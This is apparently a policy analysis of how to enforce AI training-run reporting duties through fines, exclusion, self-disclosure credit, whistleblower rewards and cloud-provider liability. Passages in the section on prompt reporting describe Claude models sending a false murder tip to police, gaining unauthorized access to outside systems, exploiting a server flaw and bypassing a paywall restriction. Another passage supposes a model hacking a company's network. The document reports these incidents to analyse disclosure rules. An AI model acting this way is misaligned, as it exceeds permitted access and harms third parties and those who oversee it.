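In early 2026 the government tried to exclude a frontier developer for reasons unrelated to reporting. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Congress wrote the laws behind that label mainly to keep adversaries from sabotaging or spying on government systems.

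Hegseth first said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. That ban could have covered Amazon and Google, which sell to the military and supply Anthropic with computing power. The formal notice in March was narrower. According to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, it covered only the use of Claude in work on Pentagon contracts.

The government's dependence on Anthropic slowed the exclusion but did not prevent it. Trump allowed the Pentagon and some other agencies up to six months to phase out Claude, and news organizations reported that the military used it in strikes on Iran within a day of the announcement. But the Pentagon had alternatives, and OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work the same day the talks with Anthropic collapsed.

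Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the president's order and the label under one of the laws. She found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public. On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label under the other law while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the military's control over its AI suppliers during a war. The two rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies.

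A developer that had hidden a training run would have a weaker claim of retaliation, since officials could point to a missed deadline and the number of operations the run used. It could still sue, and a judge would look closely at the government's motive if the company had recently criticized the administration. The dispute also gives developers reason to doubt that obeying the law will protect them from exclusion. If a company can lose its contracts over an unrelated disagreement, the threat of losing them is a weaker reason to file reports.

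### Exclusion or a fine in the hypothetical case

Suppose the hypothetical developer earns $500 million a year from federal contracts and $5 billion from business that depends on exports. Assume it keeps 30% of revenue as profit, loses all the affected business during an exclusion, and faces a 20% chance of each sanction.

| Sanction | Cost to the developer | Largest gain it could deter | Who else loses |
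|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act fine for 300 days | $300 million | $60 million | Few people |
| Fine of twice the cost of the run | $2 billion | $400 million | Few people |
| Debarment for three years | $450 million | $90 million | Agencies that use its models |
| Denial order for one year | $1.5 billion | $300 million | Foreign customers, foreign staff and some suppliers |

On these figures, debarment deters more than the FRONTIER Act's fine but much less than a fine of twice the cost of the run. Its effect depends almost entirely on the developer's federal sales. If those were $50 million a year, a three-year debarment would cost the developer $45 million in profit and deter only violations that gained it less than $9 million. A developer with no federal sales would lose nothing, unless it also lost private customers who needed a supplier that government contractors could use.

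The table probably overstates how well exclusion deters violations, because officials would use it less readily than a fine. If the chance of exclusion were 10%, debarment would deter only violations that gain the developer up to $45 million, and the denial order only those that gain it up to $150 million. The agency that relied most on the developer would also have the strongest reason to ask for an exception.

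Excluding a developer does little to protect the government once the developer has corrected a miscount and filed its report. Even for deliberate concealment, a fine is the better first response, because officials can base it on what the developer gained and avoid disrupting their own work. Exclusion is easier to justify if the developer ignores the fine or keeps inspectors out, because the government then has reason to doubt everything else the company tells it, including what it says about the models agencies use.

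## Credit for self-disclosure and compliance programs

Officials can fine or exclude a developer only after they find its breach, and the developer often knows first. The law can offer a lower fine for voluntary self-disclosure, in which a firm reports its violation before the government learns of it.

Self-disclosure means admitting the breach as well as filing the missing report. Suppose the hypothetical developer realizes in December that it should have reported its training run in April. If it listed the run in its January filing as if it were new, officials would learn about the run but not the breach. To earn a lower fine, it should also have to admit that the report was due on April 15 and explain why nobody sent it.

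### How large the discount must be

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when an offender will confess. If s is the full fine, p is the probability of paying it and r is the reduced fine for confessing, the offender confesses only when

r ≤ p × s

In the model, the best r equals p × s. A company deciding whether to break the law then expects to pay the same amount whether it later confesses or stays silent, so the discount does not weaken deterrence. The government also saves the cost of investigating companies that confess.

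With a $300 million fine and a 20% chance of a sanction, the hypothetical developer expects to pay $60 million on average if it stays silent. It will confess only if the discount is at least 80%, which reduces the fine to $60 million or less. A 50% discount is too small because the developer would pay $150 million for certain.

| Chance of a sanction if the developer stays silent | Most it would pay to confess | Discount needed |
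|---|---|---|
| 5% | $15 million | 95% |
| 20% | $60 million | 80% |
| 50% | $150 million | 50% |
| 90% | $270 million | 10% |

No single penalty discount for self-disclosure suits every developer. A developer that rents chips leaves billing records with a cloud provider and might expect a 50% chance of a sanction if it stays silent, while one that trains in its own data center might expect 5%. An 80% discount, which leaves 20% of the penalty in place, is more than the first developer needs to come forward but too little to persuade the second.

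The discount also has to shrink as evidence builds. Kaplow and Shavell recommend a large reduction for someone who confesses when the police know little, and a small one once they have gathered substantial evidence. Otherwise, a developer could hide a run and confess only if it expected an imminent investigation. If the chance of that happening were 40% and confessing always cost $60 million, hiding the run would cost $24 million on average, less than the $40 million gain.

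A fine that grows each day gives a developer another reason to confess early. If officials took more than five years to find an unreported run, the maximum fine under the FRONTIER Act would reach $1.826 billion, and a 20% chance of paying it would mean an expected fine of $365 million. Confessing on day 300 would then cost less than staying silent, even without a discount, but confessing after the first year would cost more.

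### Discounts in existing schemes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) halves the starting penalty for companies that disclose their own export violations. Its *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases* normally sets that penalty, before the reduction, at up to the value of the transaction, or up to the statutory maximum in an egregious case. If a reporting law treated the $1 billion cost of the hypothetical run as the transaction value, the starting penalty for a careless breach would be up to $500 million with disclosure and up to $1 billion without it. If the chance of a sanction were 20%, a developer that stayed silent would expect to pay $200 million at most.

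The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can reduce the penalty further for cooperation and for fixing the cause. It generally closes minor or technical cases within 60 days, with a warning letter or no action, according to its *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024). But a company does not know in advance how much it will save. In the same rule, BIS removed fixed percentage reductions for some mitigating factors because companies had assumed they were entitled to them. Seagate paid 14% of the maximum, so a company expecting similar treatment would see little benefit in an offer of half the maximum.

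Under the 2024 rule, BIS also treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as a reason for a higher penalty. For a 50% discount to make disclosure worthwhile in the hypothetical case, the fine for not disclosing would have to rise from $300 million to $750 million, and BIS cannot exceed the statutory maximum. The policy applies only to violations that a company has identified, so it could also discourage companies from looking for them.

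The old discounts could make penalties too small. On a $100 million transaction, the penalty for an ordinary violation that the company disclosed could not exceed $125,000. The new starting figure for the same case is up to $50 million. Based on a settlement with the engineering company Exyte, the law firm Troutman concludes that BIS will fine even companies that disclose, particularly if their compliance programs are weak. It warns that tougher treatment could lead companies to resolve violations internally instead of disclosing them.

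The Justice Department offers more in criminal cases. For export and sanctions crimes, a company that disclosed, cooperated fully and fixed the problem could previously expect a non-prosecution agreement, which spares it charges if it keeps to the terms. Under a department-wide policy of March 2026, the presumed outcome is a declination, in which prosecutors drop the case, according to Steptoe's *DOJ confirms new corporate enforcement policy applies to export control*. A developer could lose export privileges and federal contracts if convicted, so avoiding a conviction matters more to it than avoiding a $200,000 fine. A declination for the company does not protect the executives who hid the training run, so they may oppose disclosure even when it would benefit shareholders.

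The Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, in its present form since 2000, has the clearest terms. The agency waives the punitive part of a civil penalty for a company that meets nine conditions. The company must disclose within 21 days of discovery, normally correct the violation within 60 days, and come forward before the government or an outsider would have found it. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm do not qualify. If a company meets every condition except finding the violation through an audit or compliance system, the agency reduces the punitive part by 75%. The agency can still collect whatever the company gained by breaking the law.

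| Scheme | Credit | Enough at a 20% chance of a sanction? |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | Half off the starting figure, with further cuts at its discretion | Not by itself |
| Justice Department | Presumption of no prosecution | Yes, but only for the criminal case |
| Environmental audit policy, all conditions met | 100% of the punitive part | Yes, unless the recovered gain is above $60 million |
| Environmental audit policy, no systematic discovery | 75% of the punitive part | No, but close |

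Recovering what a developer gained from an unreported run prevents it from profiting by hiding the run and disclosing it later. But recovery alone doesn't punish the developer, so waiving the whole penalty is more appropriate for an engineer's miscount than for deliberate concealment.

### Whether companies respond

The best evidence comes from the environmental audit policy. In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) built a data set of disclosures made under the policy. They found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. Facilities were also more likely to report if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed.

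In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that facilities that disclosed violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators meanwhile shifted their attention to other facilities. The policy may not have caused the improvement, because well-managed facilities may be more willing to disclose violations.

Regulatory pressure seems to get companies to disclose violations more reliably than it gets them to improve. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep promises to police themselves if regulators watched them closely, and if they had made those promises without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through. An AI regulator would therefore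 still need inspections to prompt disclosures and to check what companies do afterwards.

Making disclosure easier may have little effect by itself. BIS introduced its faster process for minor violations in June 2022, but had seen no material change in the number of disclosures by the time it updated the policy in April 2023, according to WTTL's *Axelrod clarifies self disclosure policy*. Nobody knows how many violations companies committed in that period, so we can't tell from the count whether they disclosed a larger share.

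### When protection hides misconduct

The AI Incident Reporting Act limits how developers' incident reports can be used against them, rather than reducing their penalties. It bars the use of an incident report, or of material created solely to prepare one, as evidence against the developer. A broader clause in the U.S. House of Representatives text would bar federal, state and local governments from using the submitted information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it.

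The bill has three exceptions:

- Federal agencies can use the information to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety.
- Officials can use it to enforce the reporting duty itself.
- The developer remains liable for the underlying conduct if someone can prove it with information that did not come from the report.

The case for this protection is that officials need to hear about a dangerous incident within days, and a developer's lawyers will remove useful details from any document that could appear in court. But the protection could shield serious misconduct. Suppose a developer removes a safeguard to meet a release date, and its model then breaks into another company's network. The developer describes all of this in its report. California later obtains an internal memo about the safeguard and sues the developer for ignoring its own safety framework. The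 developer could argue that officials knew to look for the memo only because of the report.

The bill does not specify who must prove where the information came from. When prosecutors charge a witness the government forced to testify under immunity, they must prove that their evidence has an independent source. Prosecutors would find it very hard to meet the same rule here, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. If filing the report cut the chance of a $300 million fine for the misconduct from 20% to 5%, the developer would save $45 million on average, at no cost.

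The bill could leave regulators worse off than private victims. The hacked company could still demand the developer's original logs in a lawsuit, because the bill bars only the report and material made for it from being used as evidence. A state regulator with the same logs would be subject to the broader clause.

Congress could bar the use of a self-disclosure report as evidence but let officials use it to find the original records. It could also deny protection for deliberate violations, as US aviation rules do. Pilots who report a violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can avoid a penalty unless the violation was deliberate or involved a crime or an accident.

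The protection would not help a developer that admits its report is late, because officials can use a report to enforce the reporting duty. The Secretary of Commerce would have to consider any good-faith effort to comply when setting the fine, but the bill does not specify a discount. Specifying one would give developers a reason to correct missed deadlines.

### What "prompt" should mean

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The company had set it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam.

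Anthropic discovered the incident on September 28, told the police on October 7 and published a report on October 9. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" it unacceptable, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic took 72 days to discover the incident and another nine to tell the police, for a total of 81 days.

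The next table treats four deadlines as if they had covered the tip. All four run from discovery.

| Rule | Time allowed | Deadline | Anthropic's notice on October 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | October 1 | Six days late |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days | October 5 | Two days late |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | October 13 | On time |
| Environmental audit policy | 21 days | October 19 | On time |

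Even the strictest of these rules would have applied only to the last nine days. A deadline that starts at discovery gives a company no reason to search its records sooner. For training runs, Congress could require developers to total their compute every quarter and treat them as knowing whatever a proper count would have shown. Under that rule, the hypothetical developer would have had to find its engineer's error by July.

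Speed can also make a disclosure less complete. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts to find the three incidents it disclosed in July, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. It wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an AI agent for the scan, but the scan missed some relevant transcripts. In August, while assembling material for METR, the company found the missed transcripts and identified a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the subsequent search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

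A law can avoid this trade-off by asking for a short notice first and details later. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require an initial report within seven days and supplements as the developer learns more. A developer that missed a report on a training run could likewise admit the breach within seven days and submit a full count a month later. It should keep its discount if it corrects an honest mistake in the notice, but not if it knowingly left out a second run.

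Officials also need to check how a company describes its own violation. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, such as Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. The company judged that all the cases had minimal real-world impact. It notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House, but did not publicly name the organizations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means the public cannot check the company's judgment. A regulator deciding on a discount would need the names and the underlying logs.

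### Compliance programs

A compliance program is a company's system for following the law, such as written rules, staff training and internal checks. Many agencies lower penalties for companies that have one, which can reward companies for paperwork alone. If a law takes 25% off a $300 million fine for any developer with a program, and a developer has a 20% chance of being fined, the credit has an expected value of $15 million. The developer could spend $1 million on a manual, an annual training video and a compliance officer who never sees the compute logs, and still expect to save $14 million even if the program prevented no violations.

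BIS's 2024 changes ended penalty credit for spending on compliance, according to WTTL's *Voluntary Self Disclosure Changes Codified*. The agency still considers whether the company had an adequate compliance program at the time of the violation and whether that program uncovered it. The environmental audit policy ties credit more directly to results, raising the penalty reduction from 75% to 100% if the company's own audit or compliance system found the violation. On a $300 million fine, that would save the developer another $75 million.

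Federal judges rarely give companies credit for compliance programs. The Sentencing Commission's 2022 review found that only 11 of nearly 5,000 organizations sentenced since 1992 had received a lower culpability score for having an effective one. This may be because companies with good programs are seldom sentenced, but it also suggests that having a compliance manual is not enough to earn credit. In Bank of New England's case, an internal memo on reporting helped to convict the bank.

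A regulator can test a compliance program by giving its team records of 20 invented training runs. Five might cross the reporting threshold only when the team counts fine-tuning or combines the compute from two clusters, and the regulator would count how many of those five the team catches. The regulator could also trace a real warning from an engineer to see how long it took to reach someone authorized to file a report, and whether a sales executive could overrule that person.

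These tests measure the compliance team's competence, but executives who want to hide a run will keep its records away from the team. The regulator should also use electricity bills or chip purchases to pick a data center, then ask the team to account for every chip-hour there. If the team can't get the logs, the company should get no credit for its program. Executives also have reason to let the team see everything because an employee might report the run first.

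## Whistleblower protection and rewards

Perhaps a few dozen people at a large developer know enough to calculate a run's true compute. They include the engineers who operate the cluster, the staff who plan its capacity and some executives. If the developer rents its chips, a few people at the cloud provider also know how many chip-hours it used. Any of these people could tell officials which logs to subpoena.

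Suppose 20 people know about a hidden run and each has a 2% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%. Raising each person's chance to 5% raises this to 64%. If only five people know, the corresponding chances are 10% and 23%. The real figures are probably lower, because colleagues share managers, loyalties and a financial interest in the company.

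Protection from retaliation means an employer may not fire, demote or otherwise punish someone for reporting. A secure channel, such as a government hotline or an anonymous form, lets that person report without alerting people who might retaliate. A reward is a payment for the information, usually a share of the fine. State AI laws provide protection and channels but no rewards.

### California's SB 53

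SB 53's special protections apply to a "covered employee", which the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes a safety researcher but probably not an engineer who schedules jobs on the cluster, even though the engineer knows more about the cluster's compute. Lawmakers removed contractors from the protections while narrowing the bill to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

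A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. The report can go to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with power to investigate. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives developers' incident reports.

SB 53 does not require developers to report training runs, so the fact that a run went unreported is not enough to protect an employee who discloses it. The employee would need reasonable cause to believe that the run was dangerous or that hiding it broke SB 53. A developer might break the law, for example, by leaving the model out of the summaries of internal risk that it must send to the state.

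California's general whistleblower law fills much of this gap. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of state or federal law to the government, and SB 53 leaves it intact. If Congress created a duty to report training runs, the cluster engineer could rely on the general law.

Under both California laws, an employee has to show only that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The burden of proof then shifts to the employer, which must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. A developer that laid off an engineer two weeks after a report would need evidence such as a list of planned layoffs made before the report.

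Covered employees can sue for retaliation themselves and recover legal fees (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). A judge can block a dismissal while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would deter colleagues from speaking up. But SB 53's $1 million penalty does not apply to retaliation.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone the report accuses. Anonymity is weak protection when only five people know about a run, because executives can guess who wrote the report from its contents.

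### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York's original RAISE Act protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who raised safety concerns. The amended version has no such section, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York does have whistleblower provisions outside the Act, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the state as having none.

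New York's general labor law covers former employees and individual contractors, and it counts executive orders as law (Counsel Stack, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*). It protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, even if the violation endangers nobody (Hogan Lovells, *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments*). For a missed report on a training run, this general law protects more people than SB 53's special rules. New York's new AI office can consider additional reporting requirements. If it required notice of training runs, employees could report violations of that rule too.

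From January 2027, Illinois largely copies California's rules but also lets covered employees report to the state's emergency management agency. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* also amends the state's general whistleblower law to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the AI act in good faith. That clause does not specify who must receive the disclosure, so an employee might argue that it covers disclosures to a newspaper. Unlike California's law, the AI act's own whistleblower section does not shift the burden of proof.

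Connecticut's protections took effect on October 1, 2026. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) bars policies and contracts that let a frontier developer punish any employee for activity protected by the state's general whistleblower law, such as reporting a violation of law to a public body. It also protects safety staff who report catastrophic risks. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, equal to 0.6 seconds of the hypothetical developer's revenue. The state's Attorney General can also seek an injunction, which would deter such a company more than the penalty.

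CBIA's *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* reports that the Connecticut business association objected to adding AI rules to employee protections it considered already robust. The objection is somewhat persuasive for a missed federal report, which the general law already covers, and less persuasive for a training run that is dangerous but legal.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

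In May 2025, U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report any violation of federal law "related to or committed during the development" of AI, which would clearly include failing to file a required federal report on a training run. An engineer who miscounted the compute would still be protected if they reasonably believed the developer had broken the law.

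The bill does not require the violation to be the employer's own, so a cloud provider apparently could not punish an engineer for reporting a customer's hidden run. Whistleblowers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress or a manager. Those who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, and could sue if the department made no final decision within 180 days. They could win their jobs back, double back pay, and damages. No employment contract could waive these rights. The bill offers no reward for reporting.

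*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, lists 22 groups that signed a letter backing the bill. But Legisletter's *S. 1792*, last updated in June 2026, lists no Senate action since the bill was referred to committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress does not pass it by then.

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill of that name but identify several gaps. The bill does not cover violations of state law, which contains most of the binding AI rules. It also leaves out evaluators who test a developer's models while working for someone else, which is roughly the position of METR's staff at Anthropic.

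The bill also does not fine companies for retaliation. Gitau and colleagues propose a maximum fine of 1% of worldwide revenue per violation, which would be $500 million for the hypothetical developer. Federal law already makes it a crime to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offense. That would help an employee who reported a knowing lie to BIS, but not one who reported a breach that carried only a civil penalty.

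The table assumes that Congress has created a duty to report training runs.

| Law or bill | Who it protects | Would it protect a tip about a missed report? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees who manage the risk of serious incidents | Only if the run is dangerous or breaks SB 53 |
| California's general law | All employees | Yes |
| New York's general law | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Yes |
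| Illinois AI act | Employees who manage the risk of serious incidents | Only if the run is dangerous or breaks the act |
| Illinois's general law | All employees | Yes |
| Connecticut's 2026 act | All employees for violations of law, and safety staff for dangers | Yes, through the state's general law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and contractors, current and former | Yes |

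### Paying for information

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs the best-known reward program, which Congress created in 2010. If a person voluntarily provides original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC pays that person 10% to 30% of the money collected, including the first $1 million.

The SEC awarded nearly $600 million to 68 whistleblowers in fiscal year 2023, including a record $279 million to one person. The next year it awarded about $255 million to 47 people, bringing the total since its whistleblower program began to more than $2.2 billion. IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy, credits the program in its *Issue Brief* with helping to generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade.

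The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a bill on chip smuggling, would extend this model to export controls. It would let the Commerce Department pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of any fine it collected, with no $1 million minimum. Commerce would have 60 days to decide whether a tip was credible. People could report anonymously, though they might have to identify themselves to collect an award. The Senate passed the bill on May 20, 2026, and it was pending in the House in June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026).

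Lawfare cites several reported cases of AI chip smuggling in 2024, each involving more than $100 million of goods. If the fine were twice the value of a $100 million shipment, a whistleblower would receive $20 million to $60 million. A tip about an unreported training run inside the United States would earn nothing, because the bill covers only export-control violations. If Congress put the reporting duty into the same part of the export law, the rewards would apply to it automatically.

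### The award in the hypothetical case

Suppose an engineer reports the hypothetical developer's run and the government collects the maximum fine. If that fine is $1 million, the engineer would get nothing under the SEC's formula, which requires sanctions above $1 million, and $100,000 to $300,000 under the chip bill's formula. If the fine is $300 million, as under the FRONTIER Act for a report 300 days late, the engineer would get $30 million to $90 million under either formula.

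Median pay for Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported data cited by Gitau and colleagues, so the smaller award would replace two to six months of pay. If an engineer expected to lose five years of pay, or about $2.8 million, and thought the tip had a 50% chance of leading to a fine, the fine would have to exceed $56 million for the expected value of a 10% award to cover the loss, or $19 million for a 30% award. A reward program tied to California's $1 million cap would therefore make little difference to the engineer's decision.

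Daily fines also give employees a reason to delay reporting. At $1 million a day, an engineer who reports on day 30 earns $3 million to $9 million, while one who waits until day 300 earns ten times as much. Under the chip bill, officials must consider timeliness when they set the percentage, but a range of 10% to 30% can offset only a threefold difference. The fear that a colleague will report first also discourages waiting, since the information must be new to the government. A reporting law could also cut the award for each month an employee knowingly delayed.

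### Whether rewards work

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In health care, employees revealed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries.

The authors attribute much of that difference to money. Health care fraud often cheats the government, and the False Claims Act lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what they recover. But health care differs from other industries in other ways, and the study could include only discovered frauds. In 82% of the cases that named the employee who reported the fraud, that person alleged being fired, pushed into quitting or given significantly different responsibilities as a result.

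To isolate the effect of rewards, a later study, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), examined how False Claims Act lawsuits responded to court decisions that changed whistleblowers' financial incentives. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits, longer government investigations and a higher share of settlements. If rewards had mainly attracted baseless claims, the share that settled should have fallen.

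*Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compared companies that the 2010 law newly exposed to whistleblower rewards with companies already exposed through state whistleblower laws. The likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% in the first group relative to the second. This estimate is less certain than a count of lawsuits because researchers have to infer undiscovered fraud from company accounts.

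These results support rewards for tips about hidden training runs, but the effect could be smaller because a developer can restrict knowledge of a run to a small team, whereas many employees may see signs of an accounting fraud that lasts for years. Rewards would still help if they persuaded even a few members of that team to report. If tips raised the share of breaches that officials discover from the earlier figure of 40% to 64%, and half of those cases still ended in a fine, the fine needed to deter a $40 million breach would fall from $200 million to $125 million.

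### False tips, secrets and internal channels

Rewards can attract worthless tips. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. The chip bill would let officials bar people who repeatedly send non-credible tips. It would also require anyone seeking an award to submit the information under penalty of perjury, and deny protection to people who knowingly report false information. A regulator covering about 15 developers should receive far fewer tips than the SEC, and it could check a claim about compute against the logs.

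Developers also worry that whistleblowers will reveal trade secrets. Federal law already protects people who disclose a trade secret to the government in confidence solely to report a suspected violation. A useful tip could include the cluster's location, the dates and the number of chips without revealing the model's weights or design. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, and the chip bill restricts disclosure of anything that could identify the whistleblower.

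Gitau and colleagues would also protect public disclosures if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious. That would expose more secrets, and a missed filing alone would rarely justify going public.

A large reward might also tempt employees to report to the government before the company can correct an honest mistake, though most employees who receive SEC awards raised the problem internally first. The chip bill generally denies awards to people who learn of a violation through compliance or internal audit work, unless they reported it inside the company at least 120 days earlier. A 75-day training run could begin and end in that time. The bill waives the wait if the company is obstructing an investigation or if the tip is needed to prevent significant financial harm, but it does not mention physical danger. For a run in progress, a wait of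 five or ten days would give the company enough time to file.

### Employees who own shares

Gitau and colleagues cite data in which shares make up 44% to 57% of Anthropic engineers' pay. A fine on the company would barely affect the value of those shares. If the hypothetical developer were worth $1 trillion, a $300 million fine would reduce an engineer's $5 million holding by about $1,500. But if the tip delayed a major model and the shares fell by 5%, the engineer would lose $250,000.

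Being fired could cost much more, because employees usually receive their shares over several years and lose any they have not yet received. Double back pay might not make up for this loss. If an engineer earning $557,000 a year, half of it in shares, is out of work for a year and a court excludes the shares, double back pay comes to $557,000, the same as a year's earnings. If the court includes them, it comes to $1.1 million. Gitau and colleagues find the law unsettled on whether back pay includes shares and want Congress to include them explicitly.

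Companies may use stock options to keep employees quiet. In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), Call, Kedia and Rajgopal found that companies granted more stock options to ordinary employees while misreporting their finances. Those that granted more were less likely to face whistleblower allegations. The study does not prove that the companies intended to buy silence.

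Contracts and visas add to the pressure to stay silent. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened to take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to sign an exit agreement promising not to criticize the company. It dropped the practice after press reports. Many employees need their employer's sponsorship to stay in the United States. Gitau and colleagues propose letting them stay and work for up to two years, with renewals, while a retaliation complaint is pending. For an engineer who could otherwise have to leave the country within months, that might matter more than a share of the fine, which the government could take years to collect.

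## Dividing liability between cloud providers and developers

When a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider keeps records of the training run, and the developer cannot delete them. A law could use those records by requiring providers to report large jobs, or by fining them when a customer's run goes unreported. Providers would then have their own reason to find out what large customers are doing. But they might also flood officials with useless reports or turn away customers they don't know.

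### What each party can see

A provider's billing records include the customer's identity, chip-hours, and power use. The provider usually doesn't know what the job was for, how large the model is, or whether the customer also rents from other providers, but the developer does.

Suppose a customer uses 28 million chip-hours. That is about 4 × 10^25 operations at the efficiency assumed earlier. The provider can't tell from the bill alone whether the customer trained one large model, trained ten small ones or ran a finished model for its users.

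### Four ways to assign liability

A law could divide responsibility in four ways:

- Developer alone: only the developer has to report, and only the developer pays if it doesn't.
- Provider alone: the provider has to report its customers' runs above the threshold, and pays for any it misses.
- Separate liability: each reports what it knows and pays only for faults in its own report.
- Joint liability: both are responsible for the complete report, and the government can collect the whole fine from either.

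Biden's 2023 executive order came closest to making developers and cloud providers separately liable. It imposed a reporting duty on developers and directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring cloud providers to report training runs by foreign customers.

### Two federal rules for providers

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in January of that year, would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model capable of aiding cyberattacks. They would have had 15 days to report, counted from the transaction or from when they learned of it. Each report would have included the customer's owners and source of payment, the estimated number of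 operations, the start and end dates, and how the customer protects the model's weights.

The reporting duty lost its basis when Trump revoked Biden's order, but the identity checks rested mainly on an order Trump had signed in January 2021. Officials would not have learned from either requirement about an American developer training its own model in an American cloud.

The government has since regulated providers through export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009 and 2014 that export rules did not cover the supply of cloud computing power, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they could not import. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes a new rule meant to stop this.

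Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if they have "knowledge" that a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also applies if a data center takes on such customers after buying the chips. Data centers that already served such customers have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.

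The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. At 40% utilization, those chips would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers much smaller customers than a duty to report frontier training runs would, but its definitions are useful for the hard cases below.

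### A run split among three clouds

Suppose a developer uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train one model, a third of them at each of three providers. It might train at one provider after another, which is easier than linking distant data centers. Each provider sees 4 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold.

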